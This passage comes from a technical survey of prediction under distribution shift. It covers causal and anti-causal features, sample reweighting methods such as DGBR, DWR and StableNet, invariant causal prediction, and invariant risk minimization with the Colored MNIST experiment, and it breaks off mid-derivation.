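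The reply also includes a simulation in which causal features win. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with a, its data follow

Y = βx + s(w·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of features that the paper calls non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. Training uses s = 1. Linear regression on all features did better when s stayed at 1, and regression on x alone did better when s became −1.

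Let B be the variance of w·r. If r is independent of x, the error is 1 + (1 − s)²B with all features and 1 + s²B with x alone. Dropping r therefore reduces the error only when s is below 0.5, meaning the relation has lost more than half its strength, whatever the size of B. However, r appears in the equation that generates Y, so if that equation is read as a causal model, r is a cause of Y whose effect changes. The simulation shows the harm from an unstable feature, but it doesn't show that non-causal features are the ones to distrust.

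The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but say that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such tables. They also accept that causal methods may work on other data, but put the burden of proof on those who recommend them. Machlanski and colleagues accept that non-causal relations can be stable, that datasets rarely record every cause, and that causal features may have an advantage only when the shift is large. Nastl and Hardt's simulations support the last point, since using all features did best unless the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features.

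Nastl and Hardt suggest why using all features might work best. If environments differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best classifier in one environment is also the best in the others. This condition means that the distribution of Y given all features is stable, an assumption that holds poorly for many of the shifts Liu and colleagues measured. But a classifier can tolerate some instability, because the best prediction stays the same if, for example, the probability of an outcome moves from 70% to 60%.

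They also point to two medical cases where causal reasoning may help. In one, a model trained on hospital patients with pneumonia was meant to identify those who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a lower risk of death in the records because hospitals sent them to intensive care, which they wouldn't receive at home. In the other, models that predicted deaths in hospital lost much of their accuracy when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. They lost far less when experts had grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity.

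### Keeping symptoms

Doctors diagnose an illness largely from its symptoms, which are anti-causal features. If the illness produces a symptom the same way everywhere, the symptom can be a reliable guide in a new hospital. In the two-feature example, suppose a stays at 1 and only the distribution of S changes. The relation of Y to S and V depends only on how Y and V arise, so 0.5S + 0.5V is still the best predictor.

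A stable symptom can even limit a model's error when the mechanism of Y changes. Suppose an outbreak adds 2 to every patient's severity, but doctors order follow-up as before. Predicting from S alone then gives an error of 5, because S carries no information about the outbreak. The ERM fit has an error of 1.5, because V reflects the added severity.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, turn this idea into a method for classification. They don't require the probability of Y given the chosen features to be the same everywhere. Instead they require it to have the form

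P(Y = y | X = x) = ρ_y(x, ψₑ(x)),

where ρ_y is the same in every environment e and ψₑ may change. The analyst learns ρ_y from labelled training data and estimates ψₑ from features in the new environment, without needing outcomes from there.

For example, suppose at every hospital a blood marker averages 8 in ill patients of a certain age and 2 in healthy ones. If the marker averages 3.2 among patients of that age at the training hospital, 20% of them are ill, since 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2. If it averages 5 at the new hospital, half of them are ill. The analyst can therefore tell that the risk at that age has risen from 20% to 50% without any diagnoses from the new hospital.

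The method requires a marker whose average differs between ill and healthy patients and which depends on illness and age in the same way everywhere. If the new hospital's equipment adds 1 to every reading, the estimate becomes 67%. Goddard and Xiang report that their method consistently beat the alternatives they tried, both in simulations and on data from a light tunnel, an optical device in which experimenters can change one mechanism at a time. These controlled changes suit the method better than most hospital records would.

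### Removing an unwanted influence

In text or images, the analyst can't drop an unstable feature by deleting a column. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, address this case by naming a property Z that should not affect the prediction. For a model that predicts a film's star rating from a written review, Z might be the film's genre. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

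f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

Nobody can observe the same review written about a film of another genre, so the paper derives conditions that ordinary data can test. The right condition depends on the causal direction:

- If Y influences the text, as a reviewer's rating does, the predictions must be independent of Z among cases with the same Y.
- If the text influences Y, and Y and Z share a hidden cause, the predictions must be independent of Z overall. For example, Y could be the number of readers who found a product review helpful and Z its tone. People who buy books may write more positive reviews and also mark more reviews as helpful.
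- If the text influences Y, and Y and Z are linked only because of how cases entered the data, the condition is again independence among cases with the same Y. This also requires that the part of the text unaffected by Z contain everything else needed to predict Y.

Training enforces the chosen condition by penalizing differences between the distributions of predictions for different values of Z. The wrong condition can remove useful information. Suppose that 70% of romantic comedies and 40% of horror films in the data have good ratings. A perfect predictor would predict good ratings at those same rates, so its predictions would not be independent of genre overall, even if it ignored genre completely. They would be independent of genre among films with the same rating.

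Veitch and colleagues consider new environments where only the spurious link between Y and Z changes, while the causal structure and the distribution of Y stay the same. They prove that, under each of the three conditions (the second also needs the causal effects to add up without interacting), the counterfactually invariant predictor that does best in training also does best among such predictors in the new environment. But a predictor that isn't counterfactually invariant may do better still. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful in every environment, but a predictor that is invariant to tone has to ignore that extra detail. The testable conditions are also weaker than counterfactual invariance, so a model can satisfy them and still change its predictions when Z changes.

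### What a few labelled cases can settle

Often the analyst knows which features might be unstable but not whether they shift. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin-cancer model with two causes and two groups of symptoms. One group is known to shift between populations with different skin tones, and the other may shift too. The analyst can train one model on the causes alone and another on the causes plus the uncertain symptoms. A small labelled sample from the new population can then help the analyst choose between them.

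For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues work out how large that sample must be. The important quantity is the margin Δ, the difference in error between a candidate and the best candidate in the new environment. With k candidates and n labelled cases, the choice can succeed when Δ is larger than a constant times

log(k)/n,

provided that the training sample is large and the features have not shifted too far. Below a margin of that order, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate, even with unlimited training data and only two candidates.

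In the two-feature example, the margin between the ERM fit and S alone is 2.5 at a = −1 but only 0.02 at a = 0.4. By this formula, detecting the smaller margin takes 125 times as many labelled cases. But a wrong choice at a = 0.4 increases the error by only 0.02, so the small sample is most reliable where a mistake would do the most harm. Ordinary cross-validation, which chooses by comparing errors on held-out cases, may need a margin of order 1/√n, so Kostin and colleagues use a more elaborate procedure.

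Training on the new cases alone takes on the order of d/ε labelled cases to come within ε of the best error, where d is the number of features. When the margins are large enough, this number can fall to the order of d. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, that means roughly 20 cases instead of 2,000, ignoring constant factors.

### Deciding whether to keep, test or drop a feature

The first step in choosing a feature is to ask what produces its relation to the outcome, and whether that process will be the same where the model is used. Knowing whether the feature is a cause or an effect of the outcome helps answer this but doesn't settle it.

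The feature is worth keeping if there is good reason to expect the process to stay the same. In the diabetes task, this is true of high blood pressure if diabetes affects the body in much the same way in both populations and doctors diagnose both conditions by the same standards.

The feature is worth testing if the process may differ and labelled data from several environments are available. The test is to train with and without the feature on all environments but one, compare the errors on the one left out, and repeat for each environment. It makes sense to keep the feature if it lowers the average error without raising the largest error beyond what is acceptable for the application. If it helps on average but sometimes does serious harm, it is better to try reducing its weight before dropping it. If the predictor will be used in a single known environment, a few labelled cases from there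 are better evidence than many from elsewhere. In the diabetes task, current health insurance is a good feature to test because its link to illness depends on who can get coverage.

Dropping a feature is the better choice if its relation to the outcome depends on local habits, policies or record-keeping that could vanish or reverse, and no data can show how far the relation will shift. This makes predictions on the training data worse by a measurable amount, which is 0.5 in the two-feature example. Keeping the feature is reasonable if the relation would have to fall below about 40% of its training strength before the feature did harm, as in that example, and such a fall is implausible.

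Dropping a feature doesn't always remove the problem. Without asthma as a feature, the pneumonia model would give asthmatic patients the same risk estimate as otherwise similar patients, which could still be too low for asthmatic patients at home. It is safer to record which patients received intensive care, or to exclude patients with asthma from the model's recommendations.

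## Training with one environment: reweighting the sample

With records from a single hospital, an analyst can't compare environments to find out which features are unstable. Stable learning instead changes how much each training case counts. According to *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (2022), most of these methods first learn a weight for each case so that the features become uncorrelated with one another, then train the model on the weighted data. This is meant to keep the model from relying on an unstable feature just because it is correlated with a stable one.

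### A table of 100 cases

Suppose S, V and Y are each 0 or 1. The chance that Y = 1 is 0.9 when S = 1 and 0.1 when S = 0. V has no effect on Y, but it equals S in 80 of the 100 training cases.

| S | V | Cases | Cases with Y = 1 | Weight per case | Weighted cases | Weighted cases with Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 36 | 2.5 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
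| 0 | 0 | 40 | 4 | 2.5 | 100 | 10 |

Before weighting, Y = 1 in 74% of the cases with V = 1 and in 26% of those with V = 0, so V looks like a useful predictor. The weights make the four combinations of S and V equally common. After weighting, Y = 1 in 50% of the cases for either value of V, but still in 90% of those with S = 1 and 10% of those with S = 0.

This costs precision, because the 20 cases in which S and V disagree now carry half of the total weight. The usual measure of the cost is the effective sample size,

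(Σᵢ Wᵢ)² / Σᵢ Wᵢ²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. Here it falls from 100 to 64. If S and V disagreed in only 2 of the 100 cases, one in each direction, it would fall to about 8.

Even without weighting, an ordinary regression on both S and V would give V a coefficient of zero in this table, because V adds no predictive information once S is known. Weighting helps only if something prevents the regression from separating the two features. One possible cause is a penalty on large coefficients, which analysts often add when they have few cases per feature. Suppose the analyst codes S and V as +1 and −1 and fits a linear regression that minimizes the mean squared error plus the sum of the squared coefficients. The coefficients are then 0.18 for S and 0.07 for V, because splitting the effect between two correlated features reduces the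 penalty. With the weights from the table, the coefficients are 0.20 for S and 0 for V.

### Global balancing

Kuang and colleagues adapted their weights from causal inference in 2018. To estimate a drug's effect from hospital records, statisticians often weight the patients so that those who took the drug and those who didn't have the same average age, blood pressure and so on. This requires knowing in advance which variable is the treatment. In stable prediction the analyst doesn't know which features matter, so Kuang and colleagues treat every feature as the treatment in turn. With features coded as 0 or 1, they look for the weights W that minimize

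Σⱼ ‖ mean_W(X₋ⱼ given Xⱼ = 1) − mean_W(X₋ⱼ given Xⱼ = 0) ‖²,

where X₋ⱼ stands for all features except feature j, and mean_W is the weighted average. In the table, V averages 0.8 among unweighted cases with S = 1 and 0.2 among those with S = 0. The same is true with S and V swapped, so the loss is 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. The weights in the table reduce it to zero.

Those weights follow the general formula W = 1/P(x), where P(x) is the probability of the case's combination of features. In a sample of n cases, about nP(x) have that combination, so their weights add up to about n. Every combination therefore counts equally, which makes the features independent. Kuang and colleagues prove that Y is also independent of the noisy features in the weighted data if their assumption holds and Y depends on the features only through S.

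The Global Balancing Regression algorithm fits the sample weights together with the coefficients of a logistic regression, without estimating P(x). While fitting them, it limits the balancing loss, the squared weights and the size of the coefficients.

### Overlap and empty cells

The formula 1/P(x) works only if every combination of features can occur. Kuang and colleagues call this condition overlap, meaning that each feature can be either 0 or 1 whatever the values of the other features.

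Suppose the ten cases with S = 0 and V = 1 were missing from the table. Every remaining case with V = 1 would also have S = 1, and no positive weights could change that. If the three remaining combinations of S and V had equal total weight, the weighted share with Y = 1 would be 90% at V = 1 and 50% at V = 0, so V would still look predictive. To balance the data, the analyst would have to discard either every case with V = 1 or every case with S = 0. One of the two features would then have the same value in every remaining case, so the analyst could not estimate its effect from the data.

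With many features, some combinations of values will inevitably be missing from the sample. Twenty binary features have 1,048,576 combinations, and the largest samples in the 2018 simulations had 4,000 cases, enough to cover at most 0.4% of them. According to a lemma in the same work, once half of the combinations are missing, the imbalance that remains after weighting, measured as the gap between two of the weighted averages, can be as large as 1, its maximum. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that overlap is a strong assumption and that exact balance cannot be achieved in real data with many features. They argue that approximate balance still reduces the correlations, and they bound the extra loss from imperfect balance by a term proportional to the total remaining imbalance.

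### What the weights leave unchanged

If the weights depend only on the features, the weighted distribution of the training data is

w(x)·P(x, y) = [w(x)·P(x)]·P(y | x).

Reweighting the sample changes how common each combination of features is, but not how Y is distributed for a given combination. So a flexible enough model with unlimited data learns the same prediction with or without the weights.

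In the two-feature example, the expected value of Y given S and V in training is 0.5S + 0.5V at every point. A linear regression with any weights based on S and V, including weights that make S and V independent, will return those same coefficients. The prediction still has an error of 3.5 when a = −1. The standard way to make continuous features independent is to weight each case by the product of its features' separate densities divided by their joint density. For two normal features with a correlation of at least 0.5, these weights have infinite variance. S and V have a correlation of 0.58, so weighting would also make the effective sample size fall as a share of the sample as the sample grew.

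Weighting can improve prediction when the model has the wrong form. Suppose that S₁ and S₂ are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that

Y = S₁ + S₂ + S₁S₂.

The analyst fits a linear model, which has no term for the product S₁S₂. The data also contain an unstable feature V that equals the product in 90% of training cases and has the opposite sign in the rest. The regression substitutes V for the missing term, with a coefficient of 0.8. The mean squared error is 0.36 in training but 2.92 in an environment where V equals the product in only 10% of cases. Weighting each case by 1/P(x) reduces the coefficient of V to zero, and the error becomes 1 in both environments. The weighting also reduces the effective sample size to 36 per 100 cases.

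But an analyst who added the product S₁S₂ to the model would have no error in either environment and would not need weights. Minimizing the balancing loss would also not help here, because S₁, S₂ and V are already pairwise uncorrelated, so equal weights give a loss of zero and leave V with its coefficient of 0.8. Kuang and colleagues point out that analysts can balance products of features too, but someone who knows which product to balance could usually add it to the model instead.

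Global Balancing Regression fits the weights and the coefficients together. Giving less weight to cases that the model predicts badly lowers the weighted loss, so the weights can come to depend on Y as well. This gives no reason to expect the model to drop V in the two-feature example and, if anything, makes the model more likely to keep whatever relation it has already found.

### The deep version and its tests

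Deep Global Balancing Regression (DGBR) adds an auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses the features into a shorter list of numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct them. The algorithm balances these compressed features instead of the original ones, and the logistic regression uses them to make predictions. Kuang and colleagues expect this to make overlap easier to satisfy and extreme weights rarer, and to let the model capture curved relations. They support this with a theorem that some mapping to fewer dimensions approximately preserves the distances between cases, but the theorem does not show that a trained auto-encoder will find such a mapping.

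The simulations compared DGBR with logistic regression, logistic regression on an auto-encoder's output, and Global Balancing Regression, using 20, 40 or 80 features and between 1,000 and 4,000 cases. Y depended on stable features and on products of neighboring ones, so the plain logistic model had the wrong form. The errors of the two methods without balancing varied widely as the link between the noisy features and Y changed. Global Balancing Regression's errors varied less, and DGBR's varied least. DGBR's advantage was largest when there were few cases relative to features.

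These environments violate the method's assumption, because Kuang and colleagues selected cases partly by Y. Weights based on the features can't undo that selection, so the improvement must come from reducing other sources of error. A longer version of the paper adds a simulation that selects cases only by their features. The assumption holds there, and they report the same ranking of methods.

The tests on real data used reactions to a handbag advertisement on WeChat, with 14,891 likes and 93,108 dislikes. Each feature was converted to 0 or 1, and only those with a value of 1 for between 20% and 80% of users were kept. One test created environments by selecting users so that four features unrelated to the outcome became correlated with it. DGBR had the most stable error across these environments. Another, more natural test split users by age and trained the models on users in their twenties.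 DGBR did about as well as the other methods on that group and better on the three older groups.

However, DGBR's error varied more across the four age groups than the other methods' errors did. Kuang and colleagues attributed this to differences in how often each age group liked the advertisement. When they resampled every group to match the overall rate of 13.8%, DGBR's error was the lowest on average and the most stable. That adjustment requires outcomes from the new environments. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline. Always predicting 13.8% would give a root mean squared error of about 0.34 after the adjustment.

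All the competing methods were forms of logistic regression, and the paper leaves other predictors to future work. This gap matters because the weights are supposed to compensate for a model that is too simple. A comparison with tree ensembles would show whether a more flexible model makes the weights unnecessary.

The tuning procedure also relied on the method's own estimates. Kuang and colleagues had no second environment, so they resampled the training data unevenly to create validation sets with different feature distributions. They shifted the features whose estimated effects were small after balancing. If an unstable feature had kept a large estimated effect, they would have treated it as stable and not shifted it, so the validation sets could not have revealed the mistake.

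### Decorrelated Weighting Regression

In 2020, Kuang and colleagues extended the approach to continuous features and outcomes, and made the wrong form of the model an explicit part of the problem. They assume that

Y = Sβ + g(S) + ε,

where S now stands for several stable features, g is a curved or interacting part that the analyst leaves out, and the noise ε is independent of the features. Ordinary least squares on S and V then gives V a coefficient other than zero if V is correlated with g(S), as in the example with the missing product.

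Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR) chooses weights that make the covariance of every pair of features as small as possible. It minimizes

Σⱼ ‖ Cov_W(Xⱼ, X₋ⱼ) ‖²

together with the weighted squared error of the regression. Many sets of weights can bring the covariances close to zero, so DWR also penalizes large squared weights. Under suitable conditions on the penalties, this makes the solution unique.

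Removing covariances between pairs of features does not guarantee that V is uncorrelated with g(S), so Kuang and colleagues rely on experiments for this step. In their main simulation, the omitted part was the product of three stable features. They selected cases so that a tenth of the features, all unstable, closely followed the stable part of Y. A number r set the strength and direction of that link. They trained at one positive value of r and tested at values from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3. The table gives results for training sets of 2,000 cases, with least squares first and DWR second in each pair. The coefficient error for V is the total size of its coefficients, which should all be zero.

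| Features | Training r | Coefficient error for V | Average_Error | Stability_Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.243 / 0.052 | 0.486 / 0.476 | 0.058 / 0.010 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.426 / 0.260 | 0.523 / 0.480 | 0.116 / 0.014 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 0.661 / 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.490 | 0.138 / 0.073 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.441 / 0.119 | 0.568 / 0.476 | 0.144 / 0.008 |

DWR made the error much more stable across test environments but lowered the average error only modestly. It did worse than least squares when the test environment resembled the training environment (r above 1.3) and much better when the link between V and the outcome had reversed (r below −1.3). DWR was less effective at removing V from the model when there were more features. It cut the coefficient error for V by 79% with 10 features, but by only 8% with 40.

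Least squares did not improve with more data. Its average error rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.526, as the training sample grew from 1,000 to 4,000 cases at r = 1.7. One would expect this if the error comes from the form of the model. The other baselines (lasso, ridge regression and a variant of lasso that discourages choosing correlated features) were also linear and did slightly worse than least squares. A model that included the missing product could reach an error of about 0.3, the standard deviation of the noise, in every environment. DWR's average was about 0.48, so adding the product to the model would have helped much more than weighting the cases.

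In a test on real data, the team predicted PM10, a measure of particles in the air, from temperature, humidity, pressure and wind in ten US states. They trained the models on one state. DWR did worse than the linear baselines in states with similar weather to the training state and better in the states that differed most, and it had the most stable error overall. But they tuned the models on four of the ten states, so this was not strictly a test with one environment. They also reported results for only one choice of training state.

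### Why independence removes irrelevant features

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, explain these methods as a way to select features. They define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set S for which

E[Y | S] = E[Y | all features]

in the training distribution. They assume covariate shift and overlap.

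With perfect weights and unlimited data, a weighted linear regression gives a coefficient of zero to every feature outside this set, even if the true relation is curved. When features are independent, each coefficient depends only on that feature's own covariance with Y. A feature outside the set is independent of the features that determine the expected value of Y, so its covariance with Y is zero.

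The guarantee for features inside the set is weaker. Each of them gets a nonzero coefficient under some weights that make the features independent, but may get a coefficient of zero under others. If Y = S² and the weighted distribution of S is symmetric around zero, S gets a coefficient of zero even though it completely determines Y. Symmetric features with U-shaped effects are not unusual in practice, although Xu and colleagues describe such failures as very rare. Body temperature, for example, is dangerous when it is far above or below normal.

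The word "stable" can also mislead, because the definition refers only to the training distribution. In the two-feature example, the minimal stable variable set contains both S and V because both help to predict Y in training. Weighting therefore keeps V, as the theory implies. The theory does not apply to the move from a = 1 to a = −1, which changes how Y relates to the features.

Xu and colleagues show that, with limited data, the error in the coefficients is bounded by the sum of two main terms. The first shrinks as the sample grows but increases with the largest estimated weight. The second comes from errors in the weights, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it unless the weights also become more accurate.

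They tested DWR and another method, SRDO, which aims to make the features fully independent, whereas DWR aims only for zero covariances. SRDO creates a second dataset by resampling each feature separately, which makes the features independent of each other. It then weights each original case by the ratio of how common its combination of feature values is in the second dataset to how common it is in the original. This ratio can be estimated, for example, by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart.

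The simulations had 10,000 training cases and ten features, five of which determined Y. Each method ranked the features, and a small neural network then learned to predict Y from the top five. DWR and SRDO found the right features more reliably than eight alternatives, including lasso, random forests and XGBoost, and the networks trained on the features they chose had lower and more stable errors in ten test environments. When the relation was complex and the spurious correlation strong, DWR failed, while SRDO did much better.

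In another test, with features ranked by SRDO, the network did best when given exactly five of them. A flexible network with enough data should be able to ignore the rest, so this result supports the claim that selecting features by weighting can help when data are limited. But Xu and colleagues built these environments to satisfy the covariate shift assumption, and they did not test the method on real data.

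Extreme weights are still a practical problem, and researchers are still looking for better weights. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) explores averaging sets of weights, which could help by increasing the effective sample size. Suppose two different sets of weights have the same total, and each gives the features zero means and zero covariances. Their average meets the same conditions, and its sum of squares is smaller than the average of theirs. Its effective sample size is therefore larger than that of at least one of the two sets. Averaging does not remove the more basic limit that weights depending only on the features leave the distribution of Y given the features unchanged.

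### Deep networks for images

In *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021) weight the training images so that the features a neural network computes become independent of each other. They use computed features because images have no predefined variables to decorrelate. If most training pictures of dogs show them in water, for example, pictures of dogs on land should get more weight. Their method, StableNet, alternates between training the network on the weighted images and updating the weights for the network's new features.

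Zero covariance would be a weak target, since network features can depend on each other in complicated ways. StableNet instead applies random functions of the form

√2 cos(ωx + φ)

to each feature, with ω and φ drawn at random, and reduces the covariances between the transformed features. Two features that depend on each other without being correlated will usually show a covariance after such transformations. In an experiment on NICO, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings, a version that removed only linear correlations did worse than the full method.

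A network also trains on only a small batch of images at a time, too few to measure dependence well. StableNet therefore keeps a running summary of features and weights from earlier batches and uses it when weighting the current one. Without this summary, accuracy varied noticeably more between runs.

Images suit this approach better than much tabular data does, because the distribution of the label given the image is plausibly stable, but the network may still rely on the wrong parts of the image. Zhang and colleagues used PACS, which contains photos, art, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS, which combines four photo collections. In each, they trained on three of the four domains and tested on the fourth. In the unequal mixtures, one training domain supplied five times as many images as each of the others. For NICO, they trained on eight settings per object and tested on two. The table gives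 average accuracy for an ordinary network (ResNet-18), the best competing method in each test, and StableNet.

| Test | Ordinary network | Best competitor | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, similar amounts from each domain | 79.9% | 85.2% | 84.7% |
| PACS, unequal amounts | 72.9% | 76.1% | 79.7% |
| VLCS, similar amounts | 72.5% | 76.2% | 77.7% |
| VLCS, unequal amounts | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
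| NICO, unequal amounts | 51.7% | 57.6% | 59.8% |

StableNet beat the ordinary network by 5 to 8 points in every test. Its lead over the best competitor was smaller, and it lost to a method called RSC on PACS with similar amounts of data. Another experiment used handwritten digits on backgrounds that were linked to particular digits in training and to different digits in testing. When 95% of a digit's training images had the same kind of background, StableNet was 75.5% accurate and an ordinary network 66.1%. With random backgrounds, both were about 97% accurate.

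Every training set in these tests mixed several domains or backgrounds, so StableNet had examples of the unusual combinations to reweight. If a training set had no pictures of dogs on land, that cell would be empty, as in the table of 100 cases, and reweighting could not supply the missing examples. StableNet did not use labels identifying each image's domain. On PACS with similar amounts of data, it still scored 84.7%, above the published results of four methods that did use them (80.7% to 81.7%).

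## Training with several labelled environments: finding what stays the same

Reweighting can't remove V from the two-feature example, because nothing in the records of a single hospital shows that a can change. Records from a second hospital may show it, if the analyst knows which hospital each record came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that researchers often destroy this information by shuffling their data together before training.

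Three well-known methods use the environment labels. Invariant causal prediction requires a regression to have the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in every training environment. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires the same final prediction rule to be the best one in all of them. Risk extrapolation (V-REx) pushes the average loss toward the same value in all of them. A predictor can meet one of these requirements but fail another, even in the two-feature example.

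### Testing every set of features

Invariant causal prediction comes from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, which a journal published in 2016. It assumes that Y depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, with noise of the same distribution. The features themselves may change in any way. For linear models, the procedure is:

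1. Choose a set of features, starting with the empty set, and regress Y on it in each environment.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the residuals (the parts of Y that the regression leaves unexplained) have the same distribution in all environments. Reject the set if they differ significantly.
3. Repeat this for every other set.
4. Return only the features that belong to every set that passed.

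Suppose that one hospital has a = 1 and Var(S) = 1, and another has a = 2 and Var(S) = 4. With unlimited data, the four possible sets give these results:

| Features | Fit at a = 1 | Residual variance | Fit at a = 2 | Residual variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Rejected |
| S | S | 1 | S | 1 | Passes |
| V | 0.67V | 0.67 | 0.48V | 0.24 | Rejected |
| S and V | 0.5S + 0.5V | 0.5 | 0.2S + 0.4V | 0.2 | Rejected |

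Only the set containing S passes, so the answer is S.

The method guarantees that

P(every feature in the answer is a true cause) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate of each test, for example 5%. The proof is short. The set of true causes is one of the sets tested, and the test wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. If it passes, the answer can't contain anything outside it, because the answer includes only features that all accepted sets share. The number of other sets tested makes no difference.

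The drawback of this guarantee is that the answer may leave out true causes or be empty. Suppose that Var(S) is 1 at both hospitals. Y then has mean 0 and variance 2 at both, so the empty set passes. S passes too, but it shares no features with the empty set, so the answer is empty. Peters and colleagues give a less obvious case, in which Y is the sum of X₂, X₃ and noise, while X₃ equals −X₂ plus noise. Fixing X₂ at zero in one environment and X₃ at zero in another can leave the distribution of Y unchanged, even though both are causes.

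An empty answer is correct about what can be proved from the data, but it predicts poorly, with twice the error of S. An analyst who wants predictions could use the accepted set with the lowest error, which here is S, but this gives up the protection of the intersection. If a were 1 at both hospitals and only Var(S) changed from 1 to 4, {S} and {S, V} would both be accepted. The intersection would still be S, but the accepted set with the lowest error would include V.

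Peters and colleagues prove that the method can find all the causes in a linear model with normal noise if each feature is disturbed in some environment of its own, or if a single second environment disturbs them all. The disturbances must change the features' means or variances, and they must not act on Y directly. In some causal structures, disturbing one cause once is almost always enough. In one of their real examples, the activity of one gene varied more in gene-knockout data than in ordinary data, so the empty set failed as a set of causes. After accounting for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene passed as a possible cause.

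An analyst can also create environments by splitting one dataset by a variable that Y does not influence, such as the year of admission, and the guarantee still holds. Splitting by V would not be safe, because among patients with the same S, those with a large V tend to have a large Y, so the split itself would change the distribution of Y given S.

The search can also require too much computation. The number of sets doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at 30. The search can stop early if the empty set passes, since the answer must then be empty. Otherwise the analyst has to limit the search, for example by assuming at most three causes, which leaves 166,751 sets to test when there are 100 features. The analyst can also first discard features with a method such as the lasso, which sets many regression coefficients to zero. If this keeps all the true causes with probability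 1 − α, the guarantee weakens to 1 − 2α.

Arjovsky and colleagues also objected that the method assumes the recorded features include the causes, which makes little sense when the features are pixels. Their other objection was that it requires the noise in Y to be the same everywhere. If the noise had variance 1 at one hospital and 2 at the other, the method would reject S, even though the best prediction of Y from S would be S itself at both.

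### One prediction rule for all environments

IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the features into one or more new numbers, and a final step w, which turns those numbers into a prediction. For a photograph of a cow, Φ might keep the animal's shape and drop the color of the background. Training then has two levels:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: in every training environment e, no other final step has a lower risk than w with the same Φ.

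Here Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then w. For squared error, the constraint requires the expected value of Y given Φ(X) to be the same in all training environments, at every value of Φ(X) that they share, though the noise around that expected value may differ.

This problem is very hard to solve directly, because each constraint is itself an optimization problem that changes whenever Φ does. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore simplified it by restricting w to linear functions and turning the constraints into a penalty. The obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best final step in each environment, grows as training removes V and drops to zero only when V is completely gone. This happens because, if Φ consists of S and cV, where c is a small number, making the best use of V requires a larger weight on cV as c gets smaller. They replaced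 this penalty with one that shrinks smoothly as c does.

They also fixed w at the number 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making Φ smaller and w larger. Φ is then the whole predictor. The practical version, IRMv1, is

minimize Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ · [dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1]² }.

The derivative measures whether multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in environment e. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. At λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

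In simulations with ten causes and ten effects of the outcome, Arjovsky and colleagues trained linear models on 1,000 cases from each of three environments. IRMv1 recovered the causal weights more accurately than both ERM and invariant causal prediction, and its error was usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most features, including true causes.

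### The Colored MNIST experiment

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit predicts the label with at most 75% accuracy. They then colored each image red or green to match the resulting label, but used the wrong color for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Color predicts the label better than the digit does in training, but predicting from color is only 10% accurate in the test environment.

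| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without color | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible model that ignores color | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about 6 points of a model given no color information. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this result depended on using the test environment to select the network. Arjovsky and colleagues had trained IRM with many randomly chosen settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test one. An analyst who has never seen the new environment can't select a network this way.

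Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared error. Across the whole range of random settings, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they chose the network by its training objective, it did worse in the test environment than a model that always predicts 0. In 2026, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim found that six established methods, including ERM, IRM and V-REx, still scored around 10% on the reversed version of the task, about the accuracy of following color alone. The same training method can thus appear to solve Colored MNIST or to fail it completely, and a likely reason is how the settings are chosen.

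### When the penalty accepts V

The two-feature example shows another problem, which occurs even with unlimited data and exact optimization. Suppose that the training hospitals have a = 1 and a = 0.5, with Var(S) = 1 at both. For squared error, IRMv1's penalty is zero when

E[(Φ − Y)Φ] = 0

at each hospital. For a linear predictor Φ = bS + cV, this becomes

b² + 2abc + (2a² + 1)c² = b + 2ac.

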